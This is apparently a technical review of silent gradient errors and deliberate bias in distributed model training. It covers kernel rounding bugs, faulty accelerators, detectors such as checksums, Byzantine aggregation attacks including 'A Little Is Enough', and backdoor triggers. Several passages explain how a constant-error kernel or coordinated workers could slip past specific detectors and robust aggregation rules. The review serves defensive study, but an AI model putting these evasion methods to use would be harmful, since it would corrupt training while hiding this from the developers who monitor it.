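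The remaining error comes from rounding numbers that should add up to zero. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of a query's scores sum to zero, so anything that all the keys have in common cancels out of the query's gradient. FlashAttention-3 rounds the score gradients to BF16 before multiplying them by the keys, and the rounded numbers may not sum to zero. In one example, four keys share a first coordinate of 65,536, and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first gradient to 1, which leaves a sum of −3/1024. After multiplication by 65,536 and a scaling factor of 1/8, the query gradient in that coordinate is −24 instead of 0.

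This case is closer to what a defender would worry about, because the repaired run finished with wrong gradients and no obvious symptoms. However, the measurements mostly cover the size of the error at particular checkpoints, and don't establish that the error kept the same direction from step to step. The 450-million-parameter model also has an unusual design. In smaller models of a standard design, trained at a normal learning rate, the gradient stayed within 1% of the FP32 reference.

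Qiu and Yao's fix did not work on this model. Chen and colleagues tested the released code and found that subtracting twice the highest score made the weights too small for the kernel to handle once scores became large. Training stalled, and they stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens.

### Other software errors that went unnoticed

Errors outside the kernels can also bias every worker. To save memory, a worker often splits its share of the data into mini-batches, processes them one at a time and adds up the gradients. The loss should be an average over all the tokens, but many training programs averaged within each mini-batch first and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter one counts nine times as much. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) says that someone first noticed the discrepancy in 2021. Unsloth identified the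 averaging as the cause in October 2024, after the loss curves matched in a test without the division by token count. Rounding had been a popular explanation, but higher precision made no difference.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) explain that this averaging bug came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. It matters in fine-tuning, where text lengths vary. They measured its effect alongside a worse bug that entered DeepSpeed, a popular training library, in September 2024. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, it received the gradient from only the first mini-batch and silently lost the rest. Models still trained, but less well. In one setup, fixing the averaging alone raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, and fixing both bugs raised it to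 54.0. A comparison with an independently written training program, which scored 53.8, exposed the problem. The DeepSpeed bug discarded information more than it pushed the weights in one direction, but it had weakened the baselines in numerous published papers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, has a related problem. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, explain that BF16 rounding makes the two programs assign different probabilities to the same text, which biases the gradient. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with three more fraction bits, nearly removed the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the harm by building a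 generating program that matched the training program bit for bit. The training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.753 with the matched program, but with a standard one it rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. In another experiment, the usual measures of how far each update moves the model stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

A check can also miss an error that is present in both of the things it compares. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies systems in which the optimizer keeps its weights in FP32 and the generating program uses a copy rounded to BF16. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded copy changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 full-sized updates. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, under 1% of the copied weights changed at each step,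 and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

Developers monitor the difference between the two programs' probabilities, but both programs use the rounded weights. This difference stayed at about 0.01 per token, while the difference between the FP32 weights and the rounded copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. Gao and Gao's remedy is to use unbiased rounding, such as stochastic rounding, and to compute the training loss on the exact copy that generated the answers. It beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18 of 25 paired runs and lost by more than one point in one run.

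### Choosing a reference and the inputs to test

Checking against a more accurate calculation could have caught the FlashAttention-3 failure early. At 23.1 billion tokens, when the run still looked healthy, the error in one layer's query gradient was already 4.5 times as large as the gradient itself.

Chen and colleagues point out that developers normally validate attention kernels on random, well-behaved inputs, where these errors are small. In their experiments, the large errors appeared on inputs saved from the failing runs, so a defender would need to keep testing with inputs from the current stage of training. Detecting a malicious kernel would require the same kind of testing, because an attacker could make it misbehave only under conditions that arise in a real run.

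Even a reference implementation that runs different code can share the fault. On the saved inputs, FlashAttention-2 was as inaccurate as FlashAttention-3, and fast attention kernels from Nvidia and PyTorch still had median query-gradient errors of more than twice the gradient's size. PyTorch's slower version, which stores the full table of scores, was accurate to within 0.4% even in BF16. In Chen and colleagues' tests, using an optimized FP32 kernel throughout training made steps 33% slower. Occasional checks would slow training much less, though they could miss a fault that appears only at certain steps.

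Deciding how much disagreement to allow is also hard. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate results from distributed training with those of a reference program, and sets thresholds meant to separate normal rounding from bugs. It detected 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in the training framework Megatron-LM. However, the 0.3% error in Qiu and Yao's example would pass any threshold loose enough for BF16. Qiu and Yao found the bias by summing the signed errors in δ over many tokens and steps.

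## Amazon's training runs on faulty accelerators

The attention failures came from a faulty calculation on chips that worked correctly. Defective chips also cause silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Most earlier research on its effects simulated the faults. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service because they produced wrong results.

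### Pairing each faulty machine with a healthy one

The provider tests each node, a server with several accelerators, after installing it and again when a customer returns it. One test trains a small language model and compares the output with known correct values. The researchers, from Harvard and Amazon, borrowed 15 nodes that had failed such tests. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training.

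Ma and colleagues paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data and settings. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so training was bitwise reproducible. All the healthy nodes gave identical results, and any difference on a faulty node had to come from its hardware.

A wrong result in one layer becomes the input to the next, and after one wrong update the two nodes no longer have the same weights. To separate new errors from the consequences of old ones, the researchers measured at three levels:

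- **Parts of a layer.** After every attention calculation and every feed-forward calculation (the other main part of a layer), they compared the two nodes' results and overwrote the faulty node's result with the correct one. They call this computation synchronization. Each calculation therefore started from correct inputs.
- **One training step.** They let errors spread through the whole forward and backward pass and compared the gradients. After the optimizer step, they copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node, which they call parameter synchronization.
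- **A whole training period.** They corrected nothing, so errors could accumulate. They trained a model with about 8 billion parameters from scratch for 2,500 steps, and separately fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

### Errors in calculations and gradients

The nodes differed enormously. Six of them show the range:

| Node | Wrong values per billion in attention outputs | Largest gradient error, as a share of the gradient's length | Accuracy on CosmosQA after fine-tuning |
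|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| 1 | 15,500 | 3.7% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.8 million | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 29 million | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 14 | 0.06 | 3.7% | 89.7% |

In the worst case on Node 10, the wrong values in an attention output were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. But so few values were wrong that the largest gradient error on any node, at any step, was only 5.1% of the length of the true gradient.

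Error rate was a poor predictor of harm. Node 11 made the most errors but still produced a good model, while Node 6 made very few and ruined one. The first two columns of measurements also come from different workloads, which affect how often a fault appears. Node 14 made almost no errors when the researchers checked every part of every layer, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The researchers suspect that the frequent checks kept the accelerators less busy, and that some faults appear mainly under heavy load. If so, a defender's own checks could keep a fault from appearing.

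Zheng and colleagues report similar problems at ByteDance, where GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data and many faults appear only as the hardware ages. Their replay system helped resolve 40 incidents.

### Weights that drift while the loss looks normal

When Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the errors, the weights on the faulty nodes drifted steadily away from those on the healthy nodes, but the pretraining loss stayed nearly identical. On Node 13, the weights matched exactly for about 450 steps, then quickly diverged.

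The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, although some nodes made far more errors, and far larger ones, than others. If the drift were simply the sum of the hardware errors, the weights should have drifted much faster on the worst nodes, whether or not the errors pointed in a consistent direction. The researchers' explanation is that a hardware error only pushes training onto a slightly different path, and the shape of the loss surface then drives the two paths apart.

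This makes the distance between two sets of weights hard for a defender to interpret. In a bitwise reproducible run, any distance proves that something went wrong, but the defender can infer little from its size about how large the error was or whether it was a bias.

The fine-tuning results were similar, with exceptions. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a healthy node with the training data in a new order, which changed 6.7% of the answers on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test. Apart from Node 6, the faulty nodes changed at most 6.2%. The paper concludes that the faults caused no more disagreement than a new data order did. This is true of most of its results, but on ScienceQA six nodes exceeded the 14.6% that came from reordering the data, and one reached 21.5%.

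The loss spiked on three nodes during fine-tuning on CosmosQA. It recovered on Nodes 4 and 7, but the spike on Node 6 came too near the end of training for the loss to recover, and the final model got every question wrong. Node 6's model for RACE, another reading test, also scored zero.

Node 10 is the most relevant case for a defender, because neither its loss curve nor its test scores would have given a developer a reason to examine it. It persistently disturbed the calculations and the gradients, but its loss matched the healthy node's in both pretraining and fine-tuning, with no spikes. Its fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the healthy node's, and more accurate on ScienceQA (88.3% compared with 84.2%).

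### What the faulty nodes reveal about deliberate bias

Node 10 shows that a machine can produce wrong gradients for thousands of steps while the loss looks normal. Errors were also easier to see in these experiments than they would be in a run with many workers, because each model ran entirely on its faulty node and averaging did not dilute the errors.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how much harm a deliberate bias could do. The researchers measured the length of each gradient error but not its direction, and accidental errors, such as flipped bits, probably don't keep pointing in the same direction for long.

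If the error at each step were 1% as long as the gradient, the errors over 2,500 steps would add up to about half the length of one gradient if their directions were random, but to 25 times its length if they all pointed the same way. That most of these nodes produced usable models is therefore weak evidence that a deliberate bias of the same size would be harmless.

Many faults are also intermittent, unlike a sustained bias. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 50 times under identical settings on a GPU at ByteDance. The loss differed in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it about 920,000 times, which produced three different wrong results. Where the correct answer was a large negative number, the GPU sometimes returned a value near zero, a large positive number or infinity.

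But hardware errors are not entirely random. On another GPU, Lei and colleagues found that the wrong values formed a regular pattern in the output, usually in groups of four, and traced them to a single execution unit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the circuits of a datacenter GPU, also found patterns in which bits flip and where the errors fall. The errors from some permanent faults could therefore include a steady component that resembles a small bias. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, describes the cumulative effect of such faults on training as largely unexplored.

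### Unstable training and limits on gradients

In follow-up experiments on 12 faulty nodes, Amazon researchers found that hardware faults do more damage when training is already unstable. With ordinary settings, the final loss on the worst node was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. With a learning rate ten times as high, results were noticeably worse on five nodes, and training collapsed on one of them. Raising Adam's decay rate β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 made results noticeably worse on six nodes, with a final loss up to 3.1% higher.

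Training was most sensitive early on. When the researchers trained on a healthy node for the first 2,000 steps and then moved to the faulty ones, the high learning rate caused almost no harm. The worst final loss was 0.05% above the healthy result.

They also tried limiting each entry of the gradient. A strict fixed limit of 0.0002 prevented the collapse at the high learning rate, but it raised the loss on the healthy node from 2.613 to 2.671. An adaptive limit worked better. It capped each entry at ten times its usual size, judged by Adam's running average of squared gradients. It also prevented the collapse, and the worst node finished 0.83% above the healthy one. Neither limit helped with a larger model on one node, where the fault produced invalid numbers.

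Like gradient clipping, these limits would let a small sustained bias through, because it would rarely push an entry over the threshold. A bias present from the start would also be part of the running average that defines the usual size.

### Why checksums missed most of the faults

A checksum can verify a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. Suppose a chip multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The result is (13, 16), and its entries add up to 29. The rows of the matrix add up to 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a fault turned the 16 into a 17, the two totals would differ.

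Because of rounding, the totals rarely match exactly, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used a standard one, which grows with the size of the numbers, the length of the sums and the coarseness of the number format. They applied the check to every linear layer, in both the forward and backward passes, while training on the faulty nodes. It raised frequent alarms on Node 14 and few or none on the others.

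They offer three possible reasons. The errors may have been too rare and too small to exceed the tolerance. They estimate that even if all of Node 10's errors in an attention output fell in one row, the row's total would change by a factor of only about five, which is unlikely to trigger the check. The check may also have slowed the accelerators enough to suppress the faults. Or the faults may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, the only operation this check covers.

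The researchers had to run the test in FP32 because its tolerance is valid only when the length of the sum times the format's rounding unit is below 0.01. For sums of 4,096 numbers, this product is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. When they tried the test in BF16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

Lei and colleagues later made checksums work for BF16 training. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in FP32, and round to BF16 only at the end. Computing the checksum before this rounding removes most of the numerical noise. In their tests, checksums computed after rounding reached a comparable detection rate only for errors about 10,000 times as large.

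Their system also compares the results of calculations that training often does twice. To save memory, developers discard some results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, and the two versions should be identical bit for bit. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the system found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Comparing repeated calculations revealed 12 of the incidents, and checksums and related warnings revealed the other six. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. In a separate test on eight faulty machines, the system detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic software detected two.

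Small errors could still go undetected because the system investigates only the most suspicious differences. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that tiny deviations may go unconfirmed. The system also compares checksum differences across workers, but it warns only about extreme outliers, such as a difference a million times the 90th percentile across workers.

A deliberate bias could also defeat the confirmation step. When a checksum looks wrong, the system repeats the calculation and reports a fault only if the two results differ. This works for the faults at ByteDance because all of them were intermittent. A compromised kernel that made the same error every time would produce two identical wrong results, and the system would apparently attribute the alarm to rounding error.

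### Alarms based on sudden changes

Other detectors look for the effects of a fault on training instead of checking individual calculations. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute a training step whenever their detector for jumps in update size raises an alarm, which happens when

change in update size > μ / (0.05 · √(rise in gradient length)),

where μ is the average change during the warm-up phase at the start of training. If the gradient's length rises by 1, the update size has to change by more than 20 times the average. If it rises by 100, twice the average is enough.

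In their tests, faults struck about once every hundred steps and lasted for one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss of a model with 1.3 billion parameters was 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults when the detector and recomputation were used. The detector slowed training by about 1%. However, the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct. A kernel with a constant error would make the same error when the step was recomputed.

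A steady bias would probably not trigger the detector. Under the formula, the threshold becomes infinite when the gradient's length doesn't rise, and the detector's only other rule flags infinite or invalid gradients.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that even large errors can have little effect on the loss, depending on where they occur. They flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of two small language models. Errors in the values or the feed-forward calculations disturbed the loss strongly at first, but most of the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, yet caused the largest lasting differences. A developer who ranks faults by the size of the loss spike would therefore rank some of the most harmful ones lowest.

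Their defense has three parts. It calculates queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. It also measures how much selected layers amplify the signal on each worker and compares this with the median of the other workers. Finally, it multiplies the loss by a large power of two before the backward pass, then divides the gradients by the same number. This doesn't change the update, but it shifts the gradients to a range where a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

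Xia and colleagues compared several defenses on a model with about a billion parameters, injecting 813 faults of ten corrupted values each:

| Defense | Increase in final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 |
| Alarm for loss spikes | 0.0172 |
| Detector of Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 |
| *TrainSDC* | About 0 |

The loss alarm did not change the final result. The update detector helped, but this implementation of it slowed training by 12%, much more than its designers had measured. *TrainSDC* slowed training by 1.65% on this model and 6.76% on a second one.

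Even *TrainSDC* did not catch every fault. When a fault in the forward pass corrupted only ten values, it raised an alarm in 43% of cases on one model and 41% on the other. With 100,000 corrupted values, the rates were 86% and 78%. The faults it missed evidently did little damage in these tests, but they were random and brief, so they could not add up in one direction.

The design relies on faults being temporary and not affecting two calculations identically. A compromised kernel that miscalculates queries in the same way each time would produce matching fingerprints, and no worker would stand out from the median. A bias on one worker would be easier to find, but only if it changed the signal's strength by more than the threshold. The researchers set that threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from normal differences between workers.

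### Models that adapt to a permanent fault

All these detectors look for a disturbance. If a fault is present throughout training, the model may adapt to it, and there may be no disturbance to find. In a 2025 presentation, *ML Accelerator Reliability*, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues from MIT and the chipmaker AMD trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on a simulated accelerator in which one bit of the circuitry that handles weights was permanently stuck at zero.

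Accuracy on the training images, measured with the fault present, looked normal. But when the researchers turned to other images and ran the model without the fault, its accuracy was severely degraded, and it kept getting worse as training continued. A model trained without the fault reached about 79% accuracy. The researchers write that a fault can sometimes leave the resulting model "nearly useless" even though accuracy never drops sharply during training.

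The researchers' tentative explanation is that the model adapts to the faulty hardware and comes to depend on it. For instance, if a circuit always returned half the correct value, training could compensate by doubling the weights involved. On a working chip, those weights would produce twice the correct value. The presentation describes this as ongoing research, and the researchers did not yet know under which conditions it happens.

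Adaptation seems most likely when every worker has the same fault. If only one worker in a thousand has it, the gradients from the others keep the weights suited to correct hardware. A developer could check for adaptation by regularly testing saved checkpoints on a different type of chip with independently written kernels. A large drop in accuracy would suggest it. This test would not detect a bias that changed the weights without making the model depend on the fault, because the model would behave the same on either chip.

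## The "A Little Is Enough" attack on distributed learning

The faults on Amazon's nodes were accidents, so their errors had no common aim, but an attacker who controls several workers can make them all push the model in the same direction. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such workers can defeat robust aggregation with small changes. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would have to change some parameters by a large amount, so the defenses looked for outliers. But noise makes even honest workers' gradients differ, and the defenses keep a manipulated value that stays within this normal spread.

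The attack assumes that a server collects a separate update from every worker in each round. In the paper, workers train briefly and send back their new parameters instead of gradients. All workers start the round from the same parameters, so the server can compare the results much as it would compare gradients. The compromised workers don't need to see anyone else's data. Their own data comes from the same source as the honest workers' data, so they can use their own results to estimate the average and spread of the honest workers' results.

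### Why the rules keep manipulated values

Baruch and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan rules. Each needs an upper limit, m, on how many of the n workers may be bad.

Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. In the version they tested, the server finds the median of the n values and averages the n − 2m values nearest to it. Suppose seven honest workers send −1.5, −0.9, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 for one parameter. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is about 1. Two bad workers then add values of their own:

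| Both bad workers send | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The rule discards both values when they are 10, because they are so far from the median, but keeps both when they are 1. In the second case it discards three honest values at the negative end and only one at the positive end. The small change therefore moves the trimmed mean further than the large change did, and three times as far as it moves the plain average.

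Krum compares whole vectors. With n workers, m of them compromised, the server adds up each worker's squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the vector with the lowest total. In a model with d parameters, each with standard deviation s across honest workers, two honest vectors typically differ by a squared distance of 2ds², because both are noisy. A vector exactly one standard deviation from the true average in every parameter is also typically 2ds² from an honest vector, half from the honest worker's noise and half from the shift, so by this measure it is as central as an honest vector. If several compromised workers send identical copies, the distances between the copies are zero, which lowers their totals and makes Krum select one of them.

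Bulyan combines the other two rules by running Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2m candidates, then applying the trimmed mean to them. It is meant to fix a weakness in Krum, which can overlook a large change to a single parameter because one parameter barely affects the overall distance. Trimming each parameter separately catches such a change, but not a small shift in every parameter. With 51 workers, 12 of them bad, Bulyan collects 27 candidates, up to 12 of which may be manipulated, and averages only three values for each parameter.

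### Accuracy under a one-standard-deviation shift

The experiments used 51 workers to train two image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) with about 80,000 parameters and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The other classified small color photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) with about a million parameters and reached 59.6% without an attack.

Baruch and colleagues first shifted every worker's gradients, which is equivalent to a shared error. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a full one. Accuracy on MNIST stayed higher, at 89.0% and 82.4%. They explain that gradients vary less between workers on an easy task, so a shift of one standard deviation is a smaller change.

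They then compared the rules when only some of the workers were compromised. The accuracy losses below come from a CIFAR-10 test in which about 20% of workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The other two columns come from a backdoor test, also on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Accuracy lost to the shift | Accuracy on ordinary images with backdoor | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
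| Plain averaging | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging, which has no defense, did best in every column. The losses must be relative, since a model that starts at 59.6% can't lose 66 points. With Krum, accuracy fell to about 20%, nearly the same as when every worker shifted by a full standard deviation. This would be expected if Krum selected a manipulated vector in almost every round.

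Averaging dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the workers shift by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. Trimmed mean moves by roughly 0.5, assuming the honest values follow a bell curve, because it discards honest values on the side opposite the shift. Accuracy with trimmed mean was about 33%, close to the 28.4% reached when all the workers shifted by half a standard deviation.

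Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of workers compromised. It uses only one worker's vector, so a single compromised worker can determine the whole update if the server selects its vector. On MNIST, with 12 compromised workers and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, Krum again did worst and averaging best.

### The backdoor test and the limits of averaging

In the backdoor test, 12 of the 51 workers sent updates meant to make the model assign any image with a bright square in its top-left corner to one chosen class. They kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. Under plain averaging, the trigger worked on 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Under the three defenses, it worked on at least 80.7%. On MNIST, the figures were 36.9% under plain averaging and at least 99.9% under the defenses.

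Dilution explains this reversal too. With 12 of 51 workers compromised, a shift of 0.2 moves the average by less than 0.05 standard deviations, while Krum can let the full 0.2 through. Under the defenses, the CIFAR-10 model also lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. Baruch and colleagues argue that a developer training a new model probably wouldn't find this drop suspicious, because they would have no expected accuracy to compare it with.

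But averaging protects only against small shifts. When the researchers allowed a shift of one full standard deviation on MNIST and put more weight on the backdoor, the trigger worked every time under averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%. Averaging with the honest workers dilutes that shift to about 0.24 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 that was enough under Krum. A simpler backdoor, which made the model misclassify one particular image, worked more than 95% of the time, apparently under averaging as well.

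Plain averaging also fails against cruder attacks. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could have one worker send huge values that control the average while the others stay within the spread. They therefore consider plain averaging an unrealistic choice for a server and recommend a form of trimmed mean as the best existing defense.

Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, found a similar difference between mild and strong attacks. They trained an image classifier with 20 honest and five bad workers, and compared averaging with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the workers' vectors. Under three mild attacks, averaging did at least as well as the geometric median. Under a much stronger attack that chose the most damaging of four options in each round, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1%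 to 36.5% with the geometric median.

Which of these results matters more depends on what else the developer monitors. Gradient clipping already limits the damage from enormous gradients, but not from shifts within the normal spread. For a developer worried mainly about small biases in a minority of workers, replacing the average with Krum would probably make matters worse.

### Inner-product manipulation

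*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) presents a related result. Robust rules usually guarantee that the combined gradient stays within some distance of the true one. Xie and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because training depends on direction. If the true gradient is short, a combined gradient can be close to it and still point the opposite way, so that each step makes the model worse. The attack is called inner product manipulation because the inner product of the two gradients is then negative.

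In the simplest example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two bad workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. Krum fails in another example, where six honest workers send values between 0 and 0.5, averaging about 0.22, and three bad workers all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the three identical values are so close to each other and to the lowest honest values.

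An attacker can therefore defeat the median with large opposing values and Krum with small ones. Xie and colleagues confirmed both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 12 of them bad in the median test and 11 in the Krum test. Krum resisted large opposing vectors, so its designers' own tests, which used an opposite vector scaled to a large length, had not revealed the problem.

"A Little Is Enough" also proves that the median becomes easier to reverse as training approaches a solution. The true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so more honest workers send values with the wrong sign by chance. This would often happen late in a language model's training, when the gradient of a typical parameter is mostly noise. However, the proof covers the worst case, in which the bad workers fall just short of a majority.

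Small opposing vectors do little to a plain average. Malinovsky and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the workers send −0.1 times the honest average, the result still points in the same direction as the honest average and is 0.78 times as long. Optimizers that ignore the gradient's overall length, such as Muon, cancel this shrinkage.

### Larger batches leave less room to hide

The size of the shift an attacker can hide depends on how much the honest workers' gradients differ. If each worker averages its gradient over more samples, the variance falls in proportion. With 16 times as many samples, the standard deviation falls to a quarter, and so does the size of a one-standard-deviation shift.

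*On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) measured the effect with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. Three of the eight workers carried out the attack of Baruch and colleagues. The median in the table is taken separately for each parameter.

| Samples per worker | Krum, no attack | Krum, attacked | Median, no attack | Median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
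| 32 | 91.1% | 38.6% | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 56.0% | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| 512 | 86.2% | 83.4% | 87.3% | 83.3% |

With 512 samples per worker, the attack lowered accuracy by only a few points. Every run used the same total computation, so larger batches meant fewer updates, and accuracy without an attack fell by about five points. Every worker also used momentum, which *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* lists among the aids to robust rules, but momentum alone was clearly not enough against the attack at 32 samples per worker.

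Larger batches didn't rescue Krum from inner-product manipulation. Its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, at every batch size from 32 to 1,024.

In a large language-model run, the developer chooses the total batch size and divides the batch among the workers. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model used 736 sequences per step. With 92 workers, each would average its gradient over eight sequences, while with 736 workers, each would have only one sequence and its gradient would be about 2.8 times as noisy. Adding workers therefore gives each worker more room to hide a bias but less influence on the average.

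Larger batches may also help less with Adam than they did for Yang and colleagues, who used ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Adam responds to a bias's size relative to the noise, so if a larger batch halves both the noise and the largest bias it can hide, that bias still moves the weights about as far as before.

### From 51 workers to a datacenter

To control a fifth of 1,024 workers, an attacker would have to compromise about 205 of them, which would take something like a tampered shipment of chips in a mixed fleet. If all 205 shifted their gradients by one standard deviation, a plain average would move by 0.2 standard deviations at every step, more than six times its noise. A single compromised worker making the same shift would move the average by about 3% of its noise. Most of the published results therefore describe an attacker much stronger than one bad chip.

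Baruch and colleagues ran a test in which they shifted the gradients of every worker, which resembles the effect of a compromised kernel running on all of them. But the smallest shift they tried was half a standard deviation, 500 times the bias of 0.001 standard deviations that could overtake the noise in the weights within about a thousand steps. The test shows that a large shared shift does severe damage, but it doesn't show how small a harmful shift could be.

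Coordination is another obstacle. The attack works best when all the compromised workers send the same vector, close to the true average, and a single worker can't calculate that average from its own noisy gradient. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, seven of them malicious. They left out both this attack and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across many machines. Datacenter networks are faster, but the extra traffic might be noticed.

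A compromised chip could avoid communicating by adding B to its own gradient. It would keep its own noise, so its squared distance from an honest worker would be d(2s² + B²), slightly more than that between two honest workers, and Krum would be slightly less likely to select it than an honest vector. This sustained bias gains much less from robust aggregation than the coordinated attack does.

In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, also with seven bad workers out of 16, Gorbunov and colleagues did include the attack. Their defense limits how far each worker can pull the average and has randomly chosen workers recompute other workers' gradients. One checker per step was enough against every attack except this one, which required two. The defense was also more sensitive to this attack under the stricter limit, because a stricter limit makes the result behave more like a median.

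All the rules that Baruch and colleagues tested use only the current round's gradients. With a running sum for each worker, as in SafeguardSGD, a steady shift of one standard deviation per round would reach five standard deviations of the sum after 25 rounds.

### Tests on language models

Malinovsky and colleagues also ran the attack on a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Two of the nine workers shifted their vectors by 0.1 standard deviations, and the server combined the workers' vectors with a geometric median. With the Muon optimizer, perplexity per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 2.55 to 2.71. But the run without an attack had nine honest workers instead of seven. Two quite different attacks produced almost the same rise, so having two fewer honest workers may account for much of it.

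Their later experiment kept seven honest workers in every run. In the mildest attack, two other workers sent values about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average, against the direction of the gradient. Perplexity rose from 1.875 to 1.920 with Muon, a small but consistent difference. With AdamW it rose from 2.268 to 2.345, about as much as results varied from run to run. Neither experiment compared the geometric median with plain averaging, so they don't show whether the reversal that Baruch and colleagues found also occurs in language models.

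These were the closest replications in a non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have begun to study Byzantine workers with larger language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), for example, uses Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. But small image tasks remain common. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests both attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten honest workers and up to five Byzantine ones.

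The original aggregation rules remain vulnerable in recent tests. In one comparison in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), accuracy under trimmed mean fell from 42% to 1% as the share of attackers grew, and accuracy under Krum and Bulyan collapsed at smaller shares.

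## Model poisoning in federated learning

In federated learning, the workers are devices or organizations that don't belong to the developer. These workers, called clients, train a shared model on their own private data and send the results to a server. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple trains speech recognition for Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Because some clients may be malicious, researchers have studied model poisoning, the manipulation of these results, in more realistic detail than in most work on Byzantine workers.

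In each round, the server sends the current model to randomly selected clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns an update, which is the difference between its trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Similarly, a developer who uses all-reduce typically sees only the combined gradient, but could choose to save each worker's gradient.

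### Replacing the model in one round

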